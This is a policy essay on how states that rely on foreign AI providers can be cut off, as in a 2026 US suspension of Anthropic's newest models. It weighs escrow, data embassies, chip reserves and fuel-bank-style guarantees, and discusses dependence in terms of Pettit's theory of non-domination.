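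Forrester's *Total Recall* makes the same point about the small damage, but warns that the next suspension may not come so soon after a release. A year after its release, Fable would have been part of thousands of products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says affected customers would have to search their software for every request to the suspended model, including those that suppliers' products send on their behalf. They would then have to redirect the requests to a substitute and check whether it was good enough and whether their contracts and sector rules allowed it. Software that automatically adopts the newest model would be the most exposed.

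The legal reasoning does not depend on a model's age, so it would also apply to older models. Opus 4.8 remained available because the government did not name it. Repeatedly suspending only the newest models would still do some harm. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, expected British companies that build on American models to fall a step behind.

Domestic chips would not have preserved anyone's access to Fable, however. Anthropic held the weights, so a French data centre with idle GPUs could not have run it. The case is strong evidence against relying on a foreign provider's best closed model. It supports owning chips only where a country also has a good enough model to run on them, either its own or an open-weight one.

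### Earlier cutoffs

Foreign customers had lost cloud and AI services before, in quite different ways.

| When | Who lost the service | What stopped | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| From March 2022 | Customers in Russia | New sales by large American cloud companies, then many existing Microsoft products in 2024 | The companies, later under EU sanctions |
| From February 2025 | The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court | A Microsoft email account | Disputed, after US sanctions |
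| July 2024 | Developers in China | OpenAI's API | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner | Microsoft email and Teams | Microsoft, after EU sanctions |
| September 2025 | Companies under Chinese control, wherever they operate | Anthropic's models | Anthropic |

Russian customers had the most time before losing service. Microsoft, Amazon and Google stopped taking new cloud customers in Russia within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, but many existing customers kept their services for two more years. The EU then banned supplying Russian companies with business-management and design software, and Microsoft began withdrawing these products in spring 2024.

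OpenAI gave developers in China about two weeks' notice before blocking their access to its API. It had never officially offered the API there, but many had reached it by indirect routes. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.AI) quickly offered them free or cheap use of Chinese models, and Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to business customers in China through Azure. The block was therefore more inconvenient than disastrous. A country without its own AI developers would have had a harder time.

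Anthropic's ownership rule excludes any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places Anthropic does not serve, such as China. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company could therefore lose access even though Singapore was a supported country. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, so a provider may cut off customers even when doing so reduces its revenue.

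Nayara's case is the most worrying for a company that obeys its own country's law. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara, which has about 8% of India's refining capacity. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services to the company four days later. India does not recognise such sanctions, and the United States had not sanctioned Nayara. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after the suspension. Nayara had a court that could put pressure on Microsoft and a government that Microsoft had good reason not to offend, but a company in a small excluded state might have neither.

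The facts of the International Criminal Court case are less settled. The United States sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and the Associated Press reported in May that he had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft confirmed that the sanctioned official was disconnected from its services, but denied suspending services to the whole court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product because of the risk of another disconnection.

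### What happened to Italian programmers

Very few studies measure the harm a cutoff does. The best evidence comes from Italy. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. Access returned about four weeks later. Because the ban came suddenly, economists could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere.

They used difference-in-differences. Suppose 40% of Italian programmers were active on a typical day before the ban and 38% afterwards, while the French share rose from 40% to 41%. The estimated effect is a fall of three percentage points, because without the ban the Italian share would presumably have risen by one point, as the French share did.

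Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, applied this method to more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, comparing Italy with Austria and France. Among users who belonged to a company or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the ban, about half the average of 2.4%. Total activity did not fall significantly, and releases had recovered by the third working day.

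The 50% figure comes from a version that the two economists have since replaced. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of work, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban. Experienced ones did slightly worse on routine tasks.

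Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have slowed beginners down by making mistakes or by distracting them. Many people also got around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped in Italy. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, kept working, so the study measures the loss of one tool among several.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found a clearer loss over a longer period. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italians' productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, by 6.4%, and their uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. Unlike Kreitmeir and Raschky, Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners' productivity suffered most.

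The studies disagree partly because they cover different periods. Four days may be too short to show the effect on a project that takes weeks, while over four months other differences between Italy and France can affect the results. Together, the studies suggest that losing one early chatbot, when substitutes were available, reduced programmers' output by somewhere between nothing and several percent. A similar ban would probably reduce output more today, because many programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents.

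Investors seem to have expected much larger losses. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse on the stock market during the ban than less exposed ones. The direct loss of output is too small to explain that gap, since a company that lost 6.4% of its output for four weeks would lose about 0.5% of a year's output. Investors may have feared a long ban, or the exposed companies may have done worse for other reasons. A later paper by the same researchers, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

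### A simple estimate of the cost

A government deciding how much to spend on protection needs a figure for the average loss per year. A rough one is:

*L* = *f* × *d* × *c* × *s*

- *L* is the expected loss per year.
- *f* is the number of cutoffs per year.
- *d* is how many days each one lasts.
- *c* is the daily loss if all the affected work stopped.
- *s* is the share of that work that cannot move to another service.

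If the affected work is worth $10 million a day and half of it cannot move, an 18-day cutoff like the one in June 2026 would cost 18 × $10 million × 0.5, or $90 million. With one such cutoff every five years, the expected loss is $18 million a year.

| Situation | Cutoffs per year | Days | Daily loss | Share that cannot move | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the work cannot move | 0.2 | 18 | $10 million | 0.5 | $18 million |
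| Nearly all of it moves to an older model | 0.2 | 18 | $10 million | 0.05 | $1.8 million |
| A long dispute ends all foreign services | 0.05 | 365 | $10 million | 0.9 | $164 million |

These inputs are illustrative. The frequency is especially uncertain, because a government has cut foreigners off from a leading model only once in the six years since OpenAI opened its API. The third row matters most for an excluded state. A break of this kind might come once in 20 years, but its expected loss is about nine times that of the first row, because it lasts so long and leaves so few alternatives.

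At $1.17 an hour, what an H100 costs the largest cloud companies, the $18 million would pay for about 1,750 backup H100s all year, close to the yearly allowance of 1,700 in the Diffusion rule. But a backup would not prevent the whole loss. If it reduced the share of work that cannot move from 0.5 to 0.1, it would save $14.4 million a year, enough to pay for about 1,400 chips. In the second row, where nearly all the work can move to an older model, a backup of that size would be a waste of money.

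The formula uses the same *s* for every day of a cutoff, but people find substitutes after a few days, as some Italians did, so *s* should fall over time. It also treats the timing as random, although governments are most likely to cut off a service during a war or a trade dispute, when the customer's hospitals and power stations need it most. Finally, an average doesn't show the worst case. A finance ministry could absorb $18 million a year without much trouble, but the third row means a sudden loss of $3.3 billion in the year the cutoff happens, which would be a crisis.

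### Several providers under one government

Customers usually protect themselves from a supplier's failure by having a second supplier. This works well against bankruptcy, technical faults or a provider's own rules, but badly when one government controls both suppliers.

Let *q* be the yearly chance that a government cuts off all its country's providers at once, and *p* the chance that any one of them fails for its own reasons. If those separate failures are independent, the chance that a customer with *n* providers loses all of them in a year is:

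*P* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ

With *q* at 5% and *p* at 15%, a customer with one provider has a 19% chance of losing its service. With three, the chance falls to 5.3%. Even with a hundred providers, it would not fall below 5%, because there is a 5% chance of an order that stops them all.

On 26 June 2026, while Anthropic's Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the US government had approved, at the government's request. A company that had left Anthropic for OpenAI's newest model would have been unable to use it either. Both developers' older models stayed available, so customers lost only the newest generation.

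A backup provider in another country helps more, provided that its government is unlikely to cut off service at the same time. Forrester cautions that European and Chinese models carry export-control risks of their own. The EU and the United States sanctioned Russia together, so a French provider would have been a poor backup for an American one in Russia. A Chinese provider would be safer against joint Western sanctions, but it would expose the customer's data to the Chinese government. Two providers may also rely on the same cloud company or payment network, and a customer has to check for each of these links separately.

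If a customer has already downloaded an open-weight model, running it on domestic chips is one fallback that no foreign government can switch off. When the government lifted the controls on Fable, Axios noted that China was releasing open-weight models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, which had stayed available during the suspension. A country with enough chips of its own could therefore have had service of roughly the same quality as Opus, even if Opus had been cut off too.

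A hospital needs to prepare its fallback in advance by testing its summaries on the open model, keeping staff who can run it, and switching over now and then to check that this works. If it plans to run the model in someone else's data centre abroad, it also needs protection from the November 2026 American rule on rented chips.

A moderate cap on chips lets a country keep a domestic reserve of them, but a complete ban does not. Under a ban, a larger share of the country's work cannot move when its foreign service is cut off, so it loses more in each cutoff.

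## Whether supply can be guaranteed

A country that cannot buy chips for a reserve can still ask its suppliers to promise to keep serving it. Such a promise is only useful if it holds when the supplier's government wants to break it. Governments have tried to make such promises about nuclear fuel since the 1970s, with mixed results.

### Fuel from abroad instead of enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3% to 5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level, so governments worried about nuclear weapons have asked other countries to buy low-enriched uranium (LEU) abroad instead of building enrichment plants. Their reasoning resembles the narrowness argument, since the buyer keeps its electricity and gives up only the sensitive technology.

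The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, makes this request difficult. Article IV affirms the "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as they obey the treaty's rules against spreading or acquiring nuclear weapons. Members also agree to share equipment, materials and information. The article does not mention enrichment, but Iran, Brazil and many other states without nuclear weapons interpret the right to include it. American governments have generally held that the treaty gives no specific right to enrich and obliges nobody to sell enrichment machines.

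In February 2006 the Bush administration proposed the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership. A few countries would supply fuel and take it back after use, and their customers would agree not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from spent fuel. The proposal partly backfired. Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa showed new interest in enrichment, apparently because they did not want to be permanently classed as customers. When 16 countries signed the partnership's principles in September 2007, they confirmed that members would give up no rights.

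Yury Yudin's 2009 study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, describes similar resistance to other proposals of the time. Many states objected to dividing countries into those that could enrich uranium and those that could not, especially because the nuclear powers had not disarmed. Uranium exporters also wanted to sell a more valuable product than ore.

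Past cutoffs gave states another reason to resist. In a formal agreement with India in 1963, the United States committed to fuel the Tarapur power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress overrode the agreement by passing a law against nuclear fuel exports to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear sites. American deliveries ended, and France took over the supply in the early 1980s.

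Iran's grievance concerns Eurodif, a European company with an enrichment plant in southern France. In 1975, under the Shah, Iran took an indirect 10% share in the company and lent about $1 billion for the plant. The share entitled Iran to a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled much of the nuclear programme and stopped paying. It later asked for its uranium, but France refused, and the two countries argued over the loan until they settled in 1991. Iran stayed a shareholder but never received any fuel.

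Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif, a foreign enrichment venture that Iran part-owned, as proof that they must enrich uranium at home. Oliver Meier's 2006 article *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* recounts a less one-sided history, in which Iran broke off its contracts first and had no working power reactor that could have used the fuel. Iran's experience is still a warning for any country offered a stake in a foreign data centre, because part-ownership did not give Iran control over a plant on someone else's territory.

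Relying on foreign nuclear fuel has nevertheless worked well for most countries. South Korea, Sweden and Finland all run reactors on imported enriched uranium. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States and now has four large reactors. But these countries had good relations with their suppliers and could buy from several.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

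The most ambitious guarantee is a reserve of LEU owned by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agency's board approved it in December 2010. Donors including the United States, the EU and Kazakhstan gave $150 million, enough to operate the reserve for 20 years, according to NucNet. The reserve holds 90 tonnes of LEU at a metal plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, enough to run one 1,000-megawatt reactor, according to Enerdata. The world has more than 400 reactors.

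A state can use the IAEA's fuel bank only as a last resort, when exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a power station and the state cannot get fuel from the market or another government. The state must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. The agency must have found no diversion of declared material in its latest report, and its board must not be considering any safeguards issue about the country. The IAEA's director general decides whether a request qualifies. The state pays the full cost of restocking and may not enrich the fuel further or pass it on without permission.

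These conditions exclude the states most likely to be cut off for political reasons. The board has been considering Iran's safeguards record for most of the time since 2003, so Iran could seldom have qualified. The bank protects a country from a supplier's unreasonable decision only if inspectors have no doubts about that country.

The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* cites a statement from the bank's host plant that no state had requested any of the fuel since the bank opened in December 2019. This may be because the ordinary market works, or because the bank's existence discourages suppliers from cutting anyone off. Without any requests, nobody knows how well the bank would work in a crisis. The IAEA stresses that the bank does not affect any member's right to build its own fuel plants, a concession that probably made it acceptable to countries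 that had rejected the American partnership.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA has approved two other guarantees, a Russian reserve at Angarsk and a British assurance about enrichment services. The British assurance is the more useful model for AI. Britain promised in advance not to block exports of enrichment services to a qualifying buyer, and let the IAEA decide who qualifies. Under a comparable promise about AI, the supplier's government would give up its veto before any dispute began.

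### Why inference is harder to guarantee than fuel

Users cannot stockpile AI inference the way a nuclear power station can stockpile fuel, because the provider's chips produce each answer when the user asks for it. A ministry could have its archive translated in advance, but it would still need the provider for each new question. A power station refuels only every year or two, and its owner can store spare fuel, so if a supplier stops deliveries, the reactor can keep running while the owner looks for a new one.

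An AI reserve would therefore have to contain model weights, the software that runs them, and enough chips, in a place where the supplier cannot switch them off, but the restriction limits those same chips. The fuel bank could offer countries LEU without centrifuges, whereas an AI bank would have to hand over something much closer to the centrifuges.

A chip reserve also has different limits from an oil reserve. The G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) encourages oil-importing countries to build reserves in line with an international 90-day standard. A 90-day oil reserve can meet all of a country's normal demand until it runs out, while a reserve of chips for a tenth of normal AI use can meet that tenth for years but never the rest. An AI reserve therefore needs rules about which users come first.

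Many governments could afford such a reserve. The fuel bank's $150 million, spread over 20 years, comes to $7.5 million a year. An H100 costs a large cloud company $1.17 an hour, so this sum would keep about 730 of them running all year. That would be enough for three ministries of 50,000 officials to do the kind of office work they do now. Unlike LEU, however, the chips and the model would be out of date within a few years, so the reserve would need regular new deliveries from the same suppliers.

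A supplier also has more reason to hesitate over an AI bank than over a fuel bank. Low-enriched uranium can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, and a reactor uses it up. Model weights are ready for any use, good or bad, and anyone who obtains them can copy them.

An excluded state also has a weaker legal claim. No treaty gives countries a right to AI comparable to the one in Article IV, so a country that loses access to an API cannot argue that such a right includes that access.

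### What is on offer

The table compares six possible guarantees. Its last two columns cover two cases, a repeat of the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's newest models and a country whose suppliers distrust it.

| Guarantee | Who has the duty | Who enforces it | Would it have worked in June 2026? | Could an excluded state get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 "trusted partners" | Nobody so far | Nobody; the US government decides | No, talks began after the suspension | Very unlikely |
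| Provider's continuity promise | The provider | Courts, mostly by awarding damages | No | Rarely |
| Weights in escrow | The developer and the agent that holds the weights | Courts where the agent is based | Only with weights and chips already abroad and an agent willing to defy the order | Very unlikely for the best models |
| Data embassy | The host country | The host's courts and diplomacy | Only for an open-weight model | Possibly, if chips can go there |
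| Licensed national host | The host company | The supplier's government, through the licence | Technically yes, legally doubtful | Unlikely |
| Domestic chip reserve | Nobody | The state itself | Only for an open-weight model | Under a moderate cap, but not a ban |

### The G7 "trusted partners" plan

Before the suspension, Anthropic had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. They included health, power and water organisations, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in Arab News. At June's G7 summit in Evian, national representatives discussed with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a way to restore such access for "trusted partners", which could have been countries or companies.

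Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. An American official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical" (Human Events, *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced*, 2026). But Macron expected progress within weeks. The leaders' growth statement asked finance and cybersecurity officials to keep discussing frontier AI but did not mention a trusted-partner scheme.

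The phrase already had a meaning in American policy. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers and the government would together choose trusted partners to receive early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The order states that it creates no right enforceable against the United States.

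What followed was mostly an American programme for companies, beginning with the organisations that regained access to Mythos on 26 June. In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate who could use new models before their general release. A White House official denied that the White House approved companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, but reported that companies did not understand how the programme worked.

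Foreign governments had even less to rely on. In September the White House wanted to review new American models before Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangers, could see them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). About two weeks later it dropped its request that developers withhold the models, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. It was unclear whether the framework barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*).

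No public agreement seems to have come out of the G7 talks. If the White House can cut off Britain's own testers and restore their access within weeks, trusted-partner status is a favour the United States can withdraw. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that the plan would divide even American allies into ranks, with Washington deciding who may use which models and for what. An excluded state would not belong to any of these ranks.

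Macron also made a commercial argument for broader access, saying that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could stop at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's*). Fear of losing customers probably does restrain the United States to some extent, even without a treaty, but it protects large markets such as the EU best. Losing a small excluded state's business would hardly matter to an American provider, and other customers might not see that state's cutoff as a warning to themselves.

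### Promises, escrow and embassies

Microsoft made the most detailed continuity promise in April 2025. It agreed to fight suspension orders in court and to write that duty into its contracts with European governments. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use the code if it had to stop providing service. This goes further than most such promises because European companies could in principle carry on without Microsoft. However, they would also need model weights and chips to keep an AI service running.

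A contract cannot normally oblige a company to break its home country's criminal law. A customer such as a hospital may win damages, but it needs the service itself. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped serving foreigners within hours of the order, and even a fast lawsuit takes days. A provider's promise to challenge the order in court would have helped only if a judge had suspended it almost at once. Such a promise is more useful in a slow dispute, when the provider has months to prepare a case.

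Escrow is meant to protect customers from losing access by placing essential materials outside the supplier's control in advance. Companies that depend on a small software supplier often have a third party hold the source code and release it if the supplier goes bankrupt. With AI, the developer would deposit encrypted weights in the customer's country, and an agent would release the decryption key after an agreed event, such as a suspension of service longer than three days.

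The parties could split the key among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can rebuild it. Opponents of a release can then block it only if they control at least *n* − *k* + 1 shares. With five holders and three shares needed, a supplier's government that held one share could stop the release only if two other holders agreed with it. This protects against one government's decision, but it works only once, because no holder can take the key back after three have released their shares.

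Escrow has several practical weaknesses. The deposit may need an export licence. American export rules can also follow a product abroad, so an agent in Geneva that released American weights against an order would risk sanctions. The customer would have to keep idle chips ready to run the model, and developers would have to deposit every new version. Fable had been public for only three days when the order came, so its developer would have had to deposit it at launch. Developers would be very reluctant to do any of this for an excluded state, where they would also fear theft.

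A data embassy is a data centre in a foreign country with some of the legal immunities of an embassy. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, to keep copies of its essential government registers safe from invasion or attack. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter it without Estonia's consent. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments run data centres in the kingdom under their own laws.

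Such a site might give an excluded state access to chips that it could not import itself. But the immunity binds only the host, so it would not oblige Nvidia to repair the machines or Anthropic to supply a model. The American government could also refuse to license chips for the site. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese data embassy would need a licence once it had more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The excluded state would still depend on cables and the host's goodwill, much as Iran depended on France's.

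Belfield's joint project would entrust the weights to a local company, the licensed national host. Such a host could physically have kept serving users in June, but only by breaking its American licence. Its own government might order it to continue, and its managers would then face penalties in one country or the other. France could probably protect such a company better than a small state could. Belfield offered the arrangement only to countries taking part in the project.

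Once the chips have arrived, a domestic reserve does not depend on anyone's promise of supply. Ten ministries would need about 2,240 H100s for ordinary office use, or about 450 if only the most urgent fifth of their work had to continue. Universities could use the machines in normal times and give them up if foreign access were cut off, so that fewer chips sat idle. In June, such a reserve could have run a good open-weight model, but not Fable.

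The EU is planning a much larger reserve. In November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke of seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, with about €30 billion in funding (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). On the same day, Stanciuc (2026) described the plan as stalled in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*. If the EU is struggling to build its reserve even though it can buy the chips, an excluded state will find it much harder.

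### The conflict with preventing misuse

If a supplier guarantees access irrevocably, it can no longer cut off that access to stop misuse. Better drafting cannot remove this conflict between guaranteeing supply and preventing misuse. If American officials were right in June that Fable was dangerous, a perfect supply guarantee would have kept it running in every country the guarantee covered.

Suppliers could narrow the conflict by guaranteeing access only to models that add little to what attackers already have. Open-weight models rival Claude Opus 4.8, for example, so the United States would lose little control by promising never to cut off models of that class. Those models would be enough for drafting, translation and most hospital work, but not for cyber defence, where an electricity company may face attackers who have the newest models.

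Someone other than the supplier could also make the final decision, as with the fuel bank. A treaty could allow a seven-day emergency stop, after which service would resume unless an independent panel confirmed the danger. Foreign users would then have lost Fable for one week in June instead of 18 days, unless the panel had sided with the US government. The panel would need access to secret evidence about the model's flaws, and the supplier's government would have to let it decide. The United States seems unlikely to agree to this soon, given that it would not exempt even Britain in June.

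### Inspected or capped inference sites

A compromise would let the excluded state own enough chips for ordinary inference, but limit their number or have inspectors check how they are used. The supplier could not switch the chips off from abroad. The inspectors would watch for frontier training, much as IAEA inspectors watch reactors for signs of a weapons programme. The draft treaty on superintelligence would similarly let large clusters run existing models under monitoring.

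A cap on chips is enough by itself only if the country's needs are modest. Ten ministries could do their office work with 2,240 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, those chips would take about three and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion rule began to control models. That is too slow to pose much of a threat, especially as the newest models probably take far more computation. But a single ministry that uses AI agents heavily might need 22,400 chips, which could perform the same training run in about four months, and the full national cap of 50,000 could do it in two. A country that uses AI heavily therefore needs enough chips to train a powerful model, so someone has to check that it isn't using them to train one.

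Researchers have suggested ways to limit or monitor training on AI chips. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation proposed that chips should exchange data at high speed only within a fixed group. This would hinder training spread over thousands of chips, which needs constant fast exchange, more than inference, which mostly needs it within a few servers. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, so that inspectors could check whether the snapshot came from a declared training run. Either method could leave users' requests unread, which would matter a great deal to a hospital or tax office.

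Neither method is foolproof. Developers are getting better at training over slow connections. They also increasingly train models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good attempts. Generating those attempts is inference, so a site with permission only for inference could do much of the training. Inspectors who look for large training runs would also miss a small team using a finished model to plan cyberattacks.

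The supplier also has to consider what happens if the state expels the inspectors, as North Korea did at the end of 2002. The chips would keep working, and although the supplier could refuse to supply new ones, most of the old ones would still be running years later. This makes the guarantee credible to the excluded state, because its hospitals would have years instead of hours to adjust to a dispute. The supplier, however, would give up immediate control for slow pressure, and is likely to accept this only for a state it already trusts fairly well or for a site too small to do much harm.

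## Whether dependence on foreign providers is a form of denial

An excluded state without a supply guarantee can use foreign AI only as long as someone abroad permits it. Its government may call this denial even while the service works, and its suppliers may reply that they have denied it nothing. Both can be right, because they may mean different things by "denial".

### Three meanings of denial

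Denial can mean withholding, when nobody will sell a hospital the AI service it asks for. It can mean conditional supply, when the hospital gets the service only if it or its government accepts the supplier's terms. Or it can mean revocable supply, when someone else can withdraw the hospital's service at will.

The narrowness argument is a reply to the charge that restricting chip sales withholds AI from excluded states. If a clinic in an excluded state can buy good summaries from a foreign provider, nobody has withheld AI from that clinic, although its government still cannot buy the chips. The argument applies only to uses that the foreign service covers, so it fails for records that must stay in the country and for most secret work.

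The fact that ordinary uses of AI remain available partly answers complaints about conditions on access. A hospital loses nothing it needs when it accepts a ban on designing weapons. But the United States required matching investment from the United Arab Emirates in return for chip licences, and the availability of ordinary uses does not show that this price is fair.

The argument for relying on foreign providers does not answer the complaint that access can be revoked, because it depends on the supplier continuing to allow access. Supporters can correctly say that a cutoff is unlikely for most countries, but the complaint is that somebody else decides, however small the risk.

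### Power that nobody uses

Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, defends what he calls freedom as non-domination, an idea he traces from ancient Rome to the American Revolution. On this view, a person chooses freely only if nobody else has the power to interfere in the choice without that person's permission or control. This demands more than the absence of interference, which is how many people think of freedom.

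One of his examples is a benevolent colonial government that protects its subjects. They are still unfree, because they depend on the government's good will and nothing obliges it to keep treating them well. Real freedom has to be robust, meaning that it would survive if the powerful became indifferent or hostile.

Suppose a health ministry has used the same American AI model for ten years without interruption. If freedom means only the absence of interference, the ministry has lost no freedom. On Pettit's view it has been unfree from the first day, and this may affect what its government does. Before the government taxes an American company or votes against Washington at the United Nations, it has to consider whether the hospitals might lose their software.

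Pettit extends the idea to states for the sake of their citizens, since he sees no harm in dominating an organisation as such. If outsiders can deter a government from adopting certain policies, its voters no longer fully control it. For example, citizens who elect a party that promises to tax foreign cloud companies may not get the tax.

Pettit limits this protection to what he calls sovereign liberties, choices that every people could make at the same time without harming the others. These exclude attacking a neighbour, exhausting shared fish stocks or contributing one-sidedly to climate change. Pettit does not discuss AI, but his test divides its uses much as the narrowness argument does. Every country could run hospital software that summarises patients' files without harming any other. If training the most powerful models endangers people everywhere, it is probably not a sovereign liberty,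 and an international limit on it would not wrong anyone. Under the same theory, a foreign government's unchecked power over the hospital software would still be objectionable.

Pettit proposes a "straight-talk test" as a rough measure of whether a state is free. A free state's representatives should be able to deal plainly with those of other states, without "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". France seems to have passed this test in June 2026, when President Macron openly criticised the American order while French users were still cut off. A small country with one supplier might have been more guarded in its criticism.

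Pettit holds that only states that represent their people have a claim to non-domination, which would exclude many of the states that American chip controls target. *The Domination of States* argues against this restriction on the grounds that whoever dominates a state, representative or not, also dominates its people, at least in their basic power to set up their own political order. This argument seems right for ordinary uses of AI. A patient in Belarus did not choose the government and needs a correct diagnosis as much as a patient in Belgium does. The argument is less persuasive for uses that would help a government control its people.

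A more general worry is that Pettit's idea applies too widely. Almost every country could suffer if another stopped trading with it, so almost every country might count as dominated. Pettit can answer that such power comes in degrees. It is greatest when the powerful party can interfere without loss or opposition, and it shrinks as interference becomes more damaging to that party or the other side gains ways to resist. The most important facts about a supplier are therefore how much it would lose from a cutoff, whether its customers could go elsewhere, and whether they could appeal to anyone.

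### How commerce creates this power

Governments often acquire such power without having planned it. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes the world economy as networks in which nodes such as banks or data centres exchange money, goods and information. A few nodes become hubs with far more connections than the rest, because new users tend to join where others already are, and the operators of a busy hub learn from its traffic and improve it. Businesses build hubs because they are efficient, and established hubs are hard to leave.

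A government with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the government needs agencies with the legal power to give orders to the hub's operators.

The United States and its allies could both get information from SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, and cut other countries out of it. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 and again in 2018. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could also make companies hand over information from the internet, but had no domestic institution that could order them to cut another country out.

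For AI services, the American government has now used both kinds of power. Section 702 gave its intelligence agencies a way to obtain foreigners' requests, and in June 2026 a single letter from the Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, though a court may yet find the letter unlawful. A government can also benefit without cutting anyone off. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage that a position in a network gives, so a private warning during trade talks would count.

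The comparison with SWIFT is imperfect because a bank needs SWIFT to deal with other banks that use it, while a hospital's AI summaries improve little when other hospitals use the same model. AI services are concentrated mainly because the best models are expensive to train and large providers can keep their chips busy. Farrell and Newman say their theory probably does not apply to commodities that many suppliers sell without a shared network. Hosting open-weight models comes fairly close to that, since many companies can offer the same model, though they may rent their machines from the same few owners. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control nearly two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure services, according to Duffy's *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem*. The power to cut customers off is therefore strongest for the best closed models and weakest for small open ones that a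 customer can run almost anywhere.

### What users do not gain

Even a country that never loses service may miss the benefits of hosting the machines. These include skills, revenue and the power to make rules, though economists disagree about whether the skills and revenue justify the cost of building data centres. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out, in the paper presenting their 2023 census of cloud regions, that a country can most easily enforce its laws on machines in its own territory. A country that hosts training clusters could require developers to have their data and algorithms audited before a training run begins. One that hosts only older chips could still decide which finished models may run on them. A poor country with no AI data centres has little chance of doing either.

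Countries without compute then have to accept rules and standards that others wrote. Connerly adds that the harms of foreign models, such as misinformation and biased decisions, also cross borders, so these countries suffer some of the effects of a technology they did not help shape.

A country that hosts a foreign-owned data centre has only partial control over it, because the owner also has to obey its own government. Oxford Internet Institute research cited by Deloitte found public AI compute in only 34 countries, with American and Chinese companies managing 90% of the total. Deloitte expects companies from other countries to double their share by 2030, to only about a fifth.

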